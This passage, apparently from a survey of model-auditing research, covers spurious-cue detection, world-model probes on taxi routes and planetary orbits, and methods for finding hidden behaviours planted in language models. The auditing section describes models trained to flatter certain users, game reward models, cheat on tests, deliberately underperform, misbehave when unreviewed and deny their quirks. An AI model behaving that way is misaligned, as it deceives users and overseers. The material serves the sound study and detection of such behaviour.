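This method catches absurd predictions at a scale no team could manage by hand, but it is poor at catching spurious cues. A rule inferred from the training data has the same flaws as the data. For example, the program could infer from the pneumonia records that asthmatics rarely die, and it would then count a corrected model's predictions as violations. Each rule also has exceptions by design, so a violation is not always an error.

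### Letting a language model propose the cues

Automatic methods can also suggest which wrong rules a model may have learned. In *DISCO*, Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024) search a classifier's training texts for frequent word sequences associated with one prediction. They then insert each sequence into other texts about which the classifier is nearly undecided. If the classifier consistently makes that prediction, they conclude that the sequence causes it. In one example, the words "because he's" were enough to produce a negative prediction. DISCO found every shortcut that the team had planted in a reading-comprehension dataset. But it can only propose word sequences, so it cannot propose a rule that compares two sentences, such as the word-matching rule in HANS.

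UNMASK, from August 2026, has a language model write the candidates as small pieces of code. For MNLI it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each as a condition in the programming language Python that is true or false for any pair, such as "the two sentences share more than two words".
2. A different language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against the examples and sends faulty conditions back for repair. After the removal of duplicates, 172 of 625 proposals remained.
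3. A program tests whether each condition goes with a label in 70% of the sample and again in the other 30%. It keeps the ten conditions with the best combination of strength, precision and coverage.
4. A screen looks at pairs where the cue is present but the label that usually goes with it is wrong. If "not" goes with contradiction, for example, it takes the pairs that contain "not" and are not contradictions. A classifier that relies on the cue should predict contradiction for these more often than when the cue is absent.
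5. GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the cue without changing the right answer. The code confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the new pair without seeing the intended label.

The last step measures the change in the classifier's probability for the associated label $k$,

$$\Delta p=p(k\mid\text{edited pair})-p(k\mid\text{original pair}).$$

A cue counts as confirmed if the probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and a paired test gives $p<0.01$. Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts for three differently seeded copies of each. These are some of them. (The odds ratio is the odds of the label with the cue, divided by the odds without it, and the changes appear to be BERT's.)

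| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Mean change (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Implies | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first sentence, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
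| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

The edits in the first row reduce the overlap, which provides the comparison that HANS lacks. But when several cues occur in the same pair, GPT-4o removes them together, so each figure is an upper limit on the effect of that cue alone.

Some edits also change the right answer. A person who checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits judged that 45 had kept it. If the answer changes in a tenth of cases, even a perfect classifier could lower its probability for the old label by up to ten points on average, which is as large as several of the confirmed effects. The five doubtful edits were subtle (one kind softened "never" to "rarely"), so the true distortion is probably much smaller. RoBERTa's results on the same edits also suggest this, because it hardly reacted to those for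 the fourth row and should have reacted more if they had routinely changed the answer.

An edit can also leave some of the negation in place. In the worked example, the first sentence explains that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may be pagodas, and the second denies it because "no one knows" the style. GPT-4o's version of the second sentence uses "cannot" and "unknown" instead. The program counts the negation as removed because its word list includes "can't" but not "cannot". A classifier that looks for negation might still find it.

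Finally, the researchers used the confirmed cues to retrain the classifiers. The most successful method for MNLI combines the main model with a simple one that sees only the cues, so the main model gains little from learning them again. It also gives more weight to pairs that go against the cues. BERT's average on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, while its accuracy on MNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa's average on HANS rose by 4.1 points from 74.5%. BERT was still right on only 19% of the hard cases with unbroken stretches of words and 35% of those with phrases and clauses.

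Much of this gain does not require UNMASK's elaborate search. With a plainer version of the retraining method, UNMASK's cues brought BERT to 63.8% on HANS, and a simple list of the ten words most associated with the labels brought it to 60.5%, though the researchers ran the list with only one seed. MNLI's cues are also easy for a language model to find, because researchers have written about its word-overlap and negation cues for years, and GPT-4o's training data very likely included some of that work.

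### Cues that the model does not use

A cue can predict the label in the data without influencing the model. Steps 1 to 3 of UNMASK examine only the data. The researchers ran these steps on RewardBench2, a set of chatbot answers that people had accepted or rejected, and found that refusing requests for personal information was associated with acceptance, with an odds ratio of 161. They didn't test a model there, so the association is a property of the dataset and, at most, a reason to examine models trained on such data.

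One copy of RoBERTa did not use the fourth cue in the table, although that cue goes with contradiction more strongly than plain negation does in the training data. Removing the cue from 78 pairs left the copy's predictions essentially unchanged ($p=0.91$). The screen in step 4 had passed all ten cues, including this one, for both models. Pairs with the cue probably differ from pairs without it in other ways that make a classifier predict contradiction, and only the edits could show whether the model was responding to the cue or to those other differences.

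Ravuru and Srivastava also cite the last cue in the table, which has the highest odds ratio but failed verification for both models. This example is weak because the test had only 27 pairs. The average fall was 7.4 points, which is larger than for some confirmed cues, and they estimate that a test of that size had a 34% chance of detecting such an effect. The models may still use the cue.

In film reviews, the pipeline selected words such as "terrible" and "superb". Five of them had enough examples to be tested as cues on one dataset and eight on another, and the pipeline confirmed none. The average changes were 0.3 and 0.7 points. The researchers consider this the right outcome, since such words are legitimate evidence of an opinion. This does not show that BERT ignores "terrible", because the edits had to preserve the opinion and the new wording presumably gave BERT equally good evidence.

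Conversely, a cue the model uses may be sensible. In a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, UNMASK confirmed all ten of its cues. Several were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, which should not make a comment toxic, but insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, at 67 points. Retraining with these cues raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about as high as an earlier result with hand-labelled groups, so the list was useful as a whole. Someone who knows the task still has to decide whether the classifier should react to "idiot".

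### Sentence structure and subject area

The models in these experiments are classifiers, but large language models can pick up wrong rules too. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes one that few people would have thought to test. A model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" may also answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but no meaning. The team attributes this to training data on one subject often using the same few sentence patterns, so that the model comes to treat the pattern as a sign of the subject.

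To test this, they trained OLMo-2, an open family of language models, on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. Each relation, such as a person's occupation or a city's country, had its own sentence pattern, with neutral wording that did not name the relation. They then asked for the facts in five versions, using either the relation's own pattern or one from another subject area. The table gives the share of correct answers for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters. The questions about Paris are only examples of the versions.

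| Version | Illustration | Own pattern | Other area's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Where is Paris located? | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.84 | 0.50 |

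Replacing words with their opposites made no difference as long as the pattern stayed the same. Changing the pattern more than halved the score, even when the meaning was intact. The model usually failed with random words, so the nonsense question about Paris is an extreme case. Models with one billion and seven billion parameters behaved similarly.

The experiment made it hard for a model to avoid linking the sentence pattern to the type of answer. If the data record both a person's birthplace and occupation, and the wording is neutral, only the sentence pattern indicates which to give. The results therefore show that language models can learn such a link, but are weaker evidence of how often ordinary training produces one.

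Shaib and colleagues used patterns from a public collection of instructions to test models that others had trained. The seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judged the sentiment of tweets correctly 85% of the time with synonyms in the usual pattern and 48% of the time with a pattern from another area. GPT-4o's results on the tweets were similar. Llama-4-Maverick, a much larger model from Meta, gave mixed results. On a sentence-inference task, changing the pattern lowered its score with synonyms only from 0.84 to 0.81. On the tweets, changing the pattern made no difference with synonyms, and with paraphrases the model did better in the unfamiliar pattern. Llama's tweet scores are all close to multiples of a sixth or a ninth, which suggests that there were very few test items. The procedure also assumes that the auditor knows which datasets a model trained on, which is partly a guess for a closed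 model like GPT-4o. The team also found that an unexpected pairing of pattern and subject could make some models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

### Untested rules and unnatural cases

Written cases test only the rules that a person or a program has proposed. UNMASK can propose only rules that a line of code can check in a text. This excludes topic and most of style, including the house style that identified the Reuters articles in the fake news corpus. UNMASK tried 95 candidates on one of the six parts of RewardBench2 and found nothing. Its developers say they cannot tell whether that part contains no surface cues or only cues that their conditions cannot express. In such cases, the earlier tests that need no guess about the rule may still give a warning.

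The cases may also be so odd that failing them proves little. HANS contains sentences like "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", which many readers have to read twice. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some then said that Jerry had played the violin. A model's failure on such a sentence is less worrying than failure on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which hardly anyone misreads. Recent language models may also detect that an artificial case is a test and behave differently on it.

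A model's failure rate on constructed cases can differ from its error rate in use. BERT failed nearly all the passive sentences in HANS that do not imply the second sentence, but such sentences were so rare in MNLI that these failures had almost no effect on its accuracy there. To judge the harm, a developer has to estimate how common the failing cases will be where people use the model. The racket detector would work well for a sports broadcaster, because nearly every racket on screen appears with a player. It would work less well for a shop sorting photographs of its stock, where rackets appear without players and the 41.2% figure applies.

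## Testing whether an accurate predictor has learned the underlying law

Some models learn to continue a sequence, such as the turns of a taxi ride or the positions of a planet. A simple structure, such as a street map or the law of gravity, often underlies the sequence. Researchers say a model has a world model if it represents this structure internally. A model can predict the next item almost perfectly without a world model, and an auditor who knows the true law usually doesn't know what the model has learned instead.

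### A street map from taxi rides

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on routes through Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence listed the start, the destination and the direction of every move, but the map itself was not in the training data. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks.

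Each model's top-ranked move was legal almost 100% of the time, but a program can achieve a similar rate while ignoring the board. In a game of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which the players fill the whole board, a program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

The team therefore compared longer continuations. Their compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes routes that lead to different situations, and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are legal after only one. The team also forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's move with the legal move it ranked lowest.

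| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid rides, no detours | 1% chance of a detour per move | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 66% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 64% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 51% |

A model with a perfect map would score 1 on both tests and complete every ride. The shortest routes average about 40 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, about two thirds of rides have no detour. The first model completed 66% of its rides, which suggests that it failed on nearly every ride with a detour.

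The team also drew the map implied by each model's routes, using a program that added a false street only when a route could not follow a real one. The map for the random-walk model had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers above other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the team put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one.

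### A good map inside the network

The model that produced that impossible map, the best of the three, also contains an accurate map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They then edited this activity to move the taxi to another intersection. The model chose the correct move for the new location in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when the edit used random intersections.

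Most of the model's illegal moves happen when it fails to track the taxi's location. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping directions, and if the signal for the true one is weak, others can interfere. The signal is weakest late in a ride when the destination is still far away. Such situations made up 0.1% of the model's usual data but 5.4% of the data used to reconstruct the map. The control with random errors could not rule out this explanation, because these errors are systematic. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true intersection, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on a severe detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already changed the start and end points in its version of the benchmark, so that poor long-range planning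 would not be mistaken for a faulty map.

The original conclusion is better supported for the two models trained on shortest routes, in which Beckmann and colleagues could read only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections with the same reliability. A model can fail on detours because it has no map or because it has lost track of its position, so hand-built test cases may show that it fails without showing why.

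### The inductive bias probe

Detours test a model on the task it was trained for. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead examines what a model learns when it is fine-tuned, or trained further, on a small new dataset. Many rules fit a small dataset, so the model's predictions for new inputs depend on its inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to learn. If it has learned the true law, those predictions should depend only on the state, meaning whatever determines the future under that law. In a board game, for example, the state is the arrangement of pieces.

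The simplest version of the probe works as follows:

1. The auditor names a law, which assigns a state $\phi(x)$ to every input sequence $x$.
2. A program gives each state a label of 0 or 1 at random and draws a small set of labelled examples. It repeats this with new labels, for 100 datasets of 100 examples each.
3. The auditor fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each dataset $D$ and records its predictions $\hat m_D(x)$ for the same new inputs.
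4. The auditor compares the predictions for pairs of inputs across all the copies.

Two measures summarise the comparison:

$$\text{R-IB}=P\big(\hat m_D(X_i)=\hat m_D(X_j)\mid \phi(X_i)=\phi(X_j)\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB}=1-P\big(\hat m_D(X_i)=\hat m_D(X_j)\mid \phi(X_i)\ne\phi(X_j)\big).$$

R-IB is high if inputs in the same state get the same prediction, and D-IB is high if inputs in different states get different ones. A model that always predicts 1 has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero, so an auditor needs both. With random labels, even a perfect learner gives two different states the same label half the time. The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

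A transformer trained on the board game Othello chose legal moves 99.9% of the time but scored only 0.703 on R-IB and 0.624 on D-IB. It was especially likely to confuse different boards that allow the same legal moves, with a D-IB of 0.458 for those pairs compared with 0.625 for boards with different legal moves. Grouping boards by their legal moves is enough for choosing a legal move, but it loses information that other tasks need.

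A model can score low on this test and still have benefited from its original training. An untrained transformer scored 0.708 and 0.843 on the same measures, at least as well as the trained one. But when both learned to judge which player had more pieces on the board, the originally trained one was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%.

### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Its squared error in predicting a planet's next position was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

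Under Newton's laws, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These are continuous quantities, so the team replaced "same prediction" with a graded measure of similarity,

$$\hat I(x_i,x_j)=-E_D\big[(\hat m_D(x_i)-\hat m_D(x_j))^2\big],$$

and compared it with the same measure for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for similar ones.

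The team then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet of our own solar system, using 1% of the true values as training data. The predicted force vectors were poor. In a larger test with about 10,000 systems, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force and applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The right answer is $F\propto m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, among them

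$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))\quad\text{and}\quad F\propto\sin\!\big(r+8569.2+\tfrac{1}{m_1}\big).$$

Three of the five formulas did not contain the distance at all. From the oracle's predictions, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the five samples were different sets of points from one test set, and a single fine-tuned network, which computes one function, made all the predictions. The changing formulas therefore show that no short formula fits that function well. They could change even if the network didn't switch between laws.

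The oracle also had the advantage of receiving the masses. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the transformer could not infer this mass from the positions. To compensate, the team added two labelled points from every test orbit to the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose movements carry information about both masses. The resulting force law was still wrong ($F\propto m_1/e^r$), so missing information is unlikely to explain the whole failure.

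### The reply: tokens, noise and memory

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, February 2026) traced the failure to the way the positions entered the model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. Each token's internal representation starts as random numbers, so neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than distant ones, and the model has to learn their order from the data.

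The model learned this order only roughly. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe, a weighted sum fitted to estimate a quantity from a network's internal numbers, and recovered the coordinates from the trained tokens with an $R^2$ of about 0.86. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. A model that cannot measure distances accurately will struggle to compute a force that depends on distance, although this model could in principle store the positions in a form that a linear probe misses.

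In smaller experiments with simple waves, the error in the learned positions followed

$$1-R^2\approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to make up for this.

Continuous coordinates avoid the problem, but small errors grow when the model feeds its own predictions back in, and the simulated planet may fall into the sun or fly away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the model to correct such errors. With the best noise level, continuous models did better than token models at every data size. Without noise, continuous models could do worse than token models when data were plentiful, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues found that tokens worked better.

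The last change concerned the context, the number of past positions that the model can use. For a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give

$$r_{t+1}\approx 2r_t-r_{t-1}+\Delta t^2\,a(r_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the position at step $t$ and $a$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The next position thus depends on only the last two. The team trained models with different context lengths and probed them for forces and for the parameters of an ellipse, the shape that Kepler found for planetary orbits.

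| Context | Forces ($R^2$) | Ellipse parameters ($R^2$) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | Lower |

With a long context, the model apparently fits an ellipse to the whole path and continues the curve. With a context of two positions, it represents the force. A developer who chose between the two models by accuracy would pick the one that fits an ellipse.

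The reply shows that transformers can represent Newtonian forces, but its task was easier than the original one. All of its simulated planets orbit a star of the same mass, so the acceleration depends only on the position. An accurate model given two positions therefore almost has to compute something close to the acceleration, since it is the only unknown term in the equation. In the original simulations the star's mass varied, so a model would need at least a third position to infer how strongly the star pulls.

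The evidence also rests on linear probes. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) explains that researchers keep probes simple so that the result isn't trivial, and often add interventions to test whether a representation affects the output. Beckmann and colleagues intervened this way when they moved the taxi. A similar test here would change the represented force and check whether the planet's predicted path changes accordingly.

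### Whether an ellipse is a wrong rule

For a single planet around a star, Kepler's laws and Newton's law predict the same path. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets and calculated each path by solving Kepler's equation. The two sets of laws therefore agree on every example in the data, so the data doesn't determine which one a model should learn.

*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) describes Kepler's laws as real regularities that predicted planetary positions to within a small fraction of a degree, and credits Newton with the laws that explain them. An ellipse-fitting model is likewise right about isolated planets, but it fails for a planet that a large neighbour pulls off course or a spacecraft that fires its engine, because neither stays on a fixed ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based model would handle such unfamiliar situations better.

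The cosine formulas are incorrect force laws, whatever the model is for. But they describe the model after fine-tuning, which may have changed what it had learned.

### Whether fine-tuning reveals a rule or creates one

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe that left the network unchanged. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's force estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network and 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions. In the parts of the network that fine-tuning had altered most, information about speed and distance had become weaker, but information about mass had not.

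Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This explanation fits the test on our solar system, which has only one star, but it is less convincing for the five formulas, because that experiment used thousands of systems with different stars.

A correlation of 0.91 also leaves at least 17% of the variation in force unexplained ($1-0.91^2\approx0.17$). Liu and colleagues found a roughly similar figure in their long-context model and called it a partial representation. Both results are compatible with a network that represents forces approximately but doesn't have the exact law.

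Fine-tuning can also make a model's original training look more successful than it was. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had largely failed to learn a simulated supernova explosion. A linear probe on the best of the unchanged networks estimated the energy of the gas with a correlation of only 0.21, whereas full fine-tuning reached 0.71. The networks had evidently learned most of what they needed for this estimate from the fine-tuning labels. An auditor can check for this by fine-tuning an untrained copy on the same data, as Vafa and colleagues did for Othello. If the untrained copy does equally well, the result is little evidence of what the original training taught.

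Vafa and colleagues, however, define a foundation model as a learning algorithm, and their probe measures what that algorithm learns from new data. By that standard, a network that represents forces but loses that representation during fine-tuning still fails, because a scientist who adapts it to a new problem would get bad answers. A linear probe suits an auditor who wants to know what the network represents before fine-tuning.

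Fine-tuning is more informative when it compares two models under identical conditions. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several orbit models with the same 25 force labels per orbit. They measured how well the predicted and true directions agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. A plain token model scored 0.337 on average. A model that recorded positions relative to the star, and had also trained to predict how its own representation of each body changes over time, scored 0.544 and did better in 13 of 16 cases. Since the fine-tuning was the same, the difference must come from the earlier training, though this test used only one training run of each model. Both models used 7,000 bins per coordinate and a long context, so changes other than those in Liu's reply can also help. A score of 0.544 is still far from Newton's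 law.

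## Auditing language models for hidden behaviours

Some unwanted behaviours in language models appear only in certain conversations. For practising audits, researchers built a model that gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, and normal feedback to everyone else. No one in a benchmark of exam questions mentions working at Anthropic, so the model would score the same with or without this behaviour.

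Even if a test does include suitable prompts, it may include too few. When a behaviour appears on a share $q$ of prompts, a random test of $n$ prompts misses it completely with probability

$$(1-q)^n.$$

If a behaviour appears on one prompt in 1,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of missing it, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. Someone also has to notice the behaviour when it appears. Benchmarks usually grade only whether answers are correct, so they can miss a behaviour such as flattering users, which need not make any answers wrong.

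### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers plant a known behaviour in a model, and auditors who have not been told what it is try to identify it. In a 2025 game at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to cater to the supposed biases of reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered this objective, but a fourth team that could only send the model prompts did not.

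According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), the teams used sparse autoencoders among other tools and identified the objective by inspecting active features. But the successful teams also had the training data, which could have revealed the objective even if they had not looked inside the network, so the game does not show how much the autoencoders added.

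In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a game that tested ten methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench* that prompting alone was again not enough to identify these models. They also point out that nobody can repeat a game with the same people, because they know the answer once it is over. AuditBench uses an AI agent instead of human auditors.

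### AuditBench

AuditBench consists of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. One model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, another invents citations about AI safety, and a third becomes peppier as a conversation goes on. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour. They also trained each model not to admit its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger version of this training.

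The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then lists ten guesses. A run succeeds if another language model finds the planted behaviour among the ten. The team ran the agent 16 times for each model and each of 13 tool configurations, so each configuration's overall success rate is based on 896 runs. The measure is lenient because a run can succeed with nine wrong guesses, and a real auditor would have to check all ten.

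| Agent's tool | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | The agent sends messages and instructions | 35.5% |
| Text completion, generated prompts | The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, generated prompts | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, generated prompts | The model continues an answer that the tool has begun | 51.6% |
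| Petri summaries | The agent reads reports from an automatic tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best configurations, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the responses. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with plain chat (34.5–35.0%).

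Text completion with generated prompts had the highest overall success rate, 58.0%, but it worked much better on models trained on documents than on models trained on conversations. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents, which implies an average of about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model that learned its behaviour from documents may well reveal it when asked to continue a document, so part of the tool's success comes from the way the team planted the behaviour.

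The tools that read or change a model's internal activity raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against admitting the behaviour. For the corresponding models trained on conversations, success stayed at about 34%. For models given the stronger training, these tools did worse than plain chat by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

### Evidence that the agent does not use

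A tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Their transcripts suggest several reasons for the gap, including that agents often ignored useful tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, for example, the agent never used it.

Tools could also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with plain chat, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They detected deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for plain chat, but detected the withholding of information to protect animals in only 37, compared with 60. Under honesty steering, models often reported faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

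In other runs, the agent found relevant evidence but misinterpreted it. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognises the test cases. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

Sparse autoencoders did help with a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, raising success from one run in 16 to eight. Features about regulation and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. Text completion and prefilling with generated prompts each succeeded in 15 runs. The team had developed its tools on 12 models, including this one, so the gain may be larger than an auditor could expect on a new model.

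Some of the gap may be because the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model by late-2026 standards. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help with their tools.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

A planted behaviour can be easier to find than one that develops in ordinary training. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often when its subject came up, whichever method produced it. Tools that examine a model's internals still detected the quirks much more easily with some methods than with others. Quirks were often harder to find when they were mixed into the model's normal training instead of added afterwards, and generally much harder to find in models that had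 learned them from another model's answers.

Planting a behaviour can also damage a model and make it harder to audit. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 19 of these small models with the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate activity into words. The lens revealed the planted behaviour more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). They then planted medical shortcuts, including one that makes the model diagnose rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman. An auditing agent's success again depended on how well the training had preserved the model's other abilities and natural style.

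Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had planted. Their program, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An AI agent picks out an unexpected behaviour and runs 5 to 15 experiments in which it edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in one of 30.

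The team used these experiments to test interpretability tools. A second agent read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the difference was at most 15. Sparse autoencoders and two tools that describe a model's internal activity in words did not improve the agent's predictions for either of the two main models. This held for agents from three companies.

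Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with auditing games to what the tools can reveal. A planted quirk often appears in the network's activity as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word. In the natural cases, the cause was already in the prompt, and the auditor had to recognise it as the cause. One tool's output included such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

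This experiment tested whether tools help an agent judge a proposed cause, but the team also found little evidence that they help an auditor think of one. In four published cases where an interpretability tool had suggested the cause of a behaviour, Anthropic's Claude Opus could guess it from a description of the behaviour alone. However, CHIVE's evaluation covers only behaviours that a change to the prompt can explain cleanly, which an auditor can investigate by editing the prompt.

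### Learning speed as evidence

If auditors suspect a behaviour but do not know what triggers it, they can measure how easily the model learns to show it everywhere. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of the behaviour but let only a random share $p$ of the trainable weights change. They then compare the strength of the behaviour, $e$, with its strength when all of these weights can change:

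$$R=\frac{e(p)}{e(1)}.$$

A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should reach a high $R$ with a small $p$.

The team first tried this on five pairs of models. In each pair, one model misbehaved only when its instructions said that nobody would review the answers, for example by leaving out warnings about obvious dangers. Ten standard prompting attacks revealed no difference between the two models, but training 5% of the weights did, for all five behaviours. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on, although the training examples were merely related to each model's planted behaviour. The team chose those seven partly because they showed their behaviour clearly.

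The method also worked on natural behaviours. A large search by other researchers had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, falsely claim to have run code, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims and zero for the other two behaviours.

A behaviour can also be easy or hard to learn for unrelated reasons. All five planted models struggled to learn laziness, including the one that already had it, so comparing behaviours is less convincing than comparing models. The right share of weights is uncertain. For Gemma's tendency to sound distressed in long conversations, the paper reports that 5% was enough in one experiment, but 15–25% in another. The auditor must still name a behaviour to test. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

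### Tool calls on irrelevant cues

Reinforcement learning can produce a hidden behaviour without anyone training it directly. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on 500 factual questions, which often need a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which often need code. The team added an irrelevant cue to every factual question, such as a label that looked like a web-index entry. They rewarded the agent for a correct final answer, whatever tools it used. The case is only partly natural because the team planted the cue, but the agent learned to respond to it on its own.

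The team then put the cue on mathematics problems from DeepMath and from GSM8K, a set of school-level problems.

| Cue | Problems | Search rate without → with cue | Accuracy without → with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | GSM8K | 0.9% → 40.1% | 84.4% → 83.0% |
| Web-index label | DeepMath | 2.7% → 22.6% | 54.0% → 53.4% |
| "Reference" tag | GSM8K | 1.2% → 21.3% | 89.2% → 86.4% |
| Answer-format instruction | DeepMath | 1.7% → 23.4% | 57.4% → 48.8% |

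With the web-index label, accuracy hardly changed, because the agent could ignore the search result and solve the problem anyway. The reward could not discourage such searches for the same reason. The expected reward is

$$\sum_T P(T\mid x)\,P(\text{correct}\mid x,T),$$

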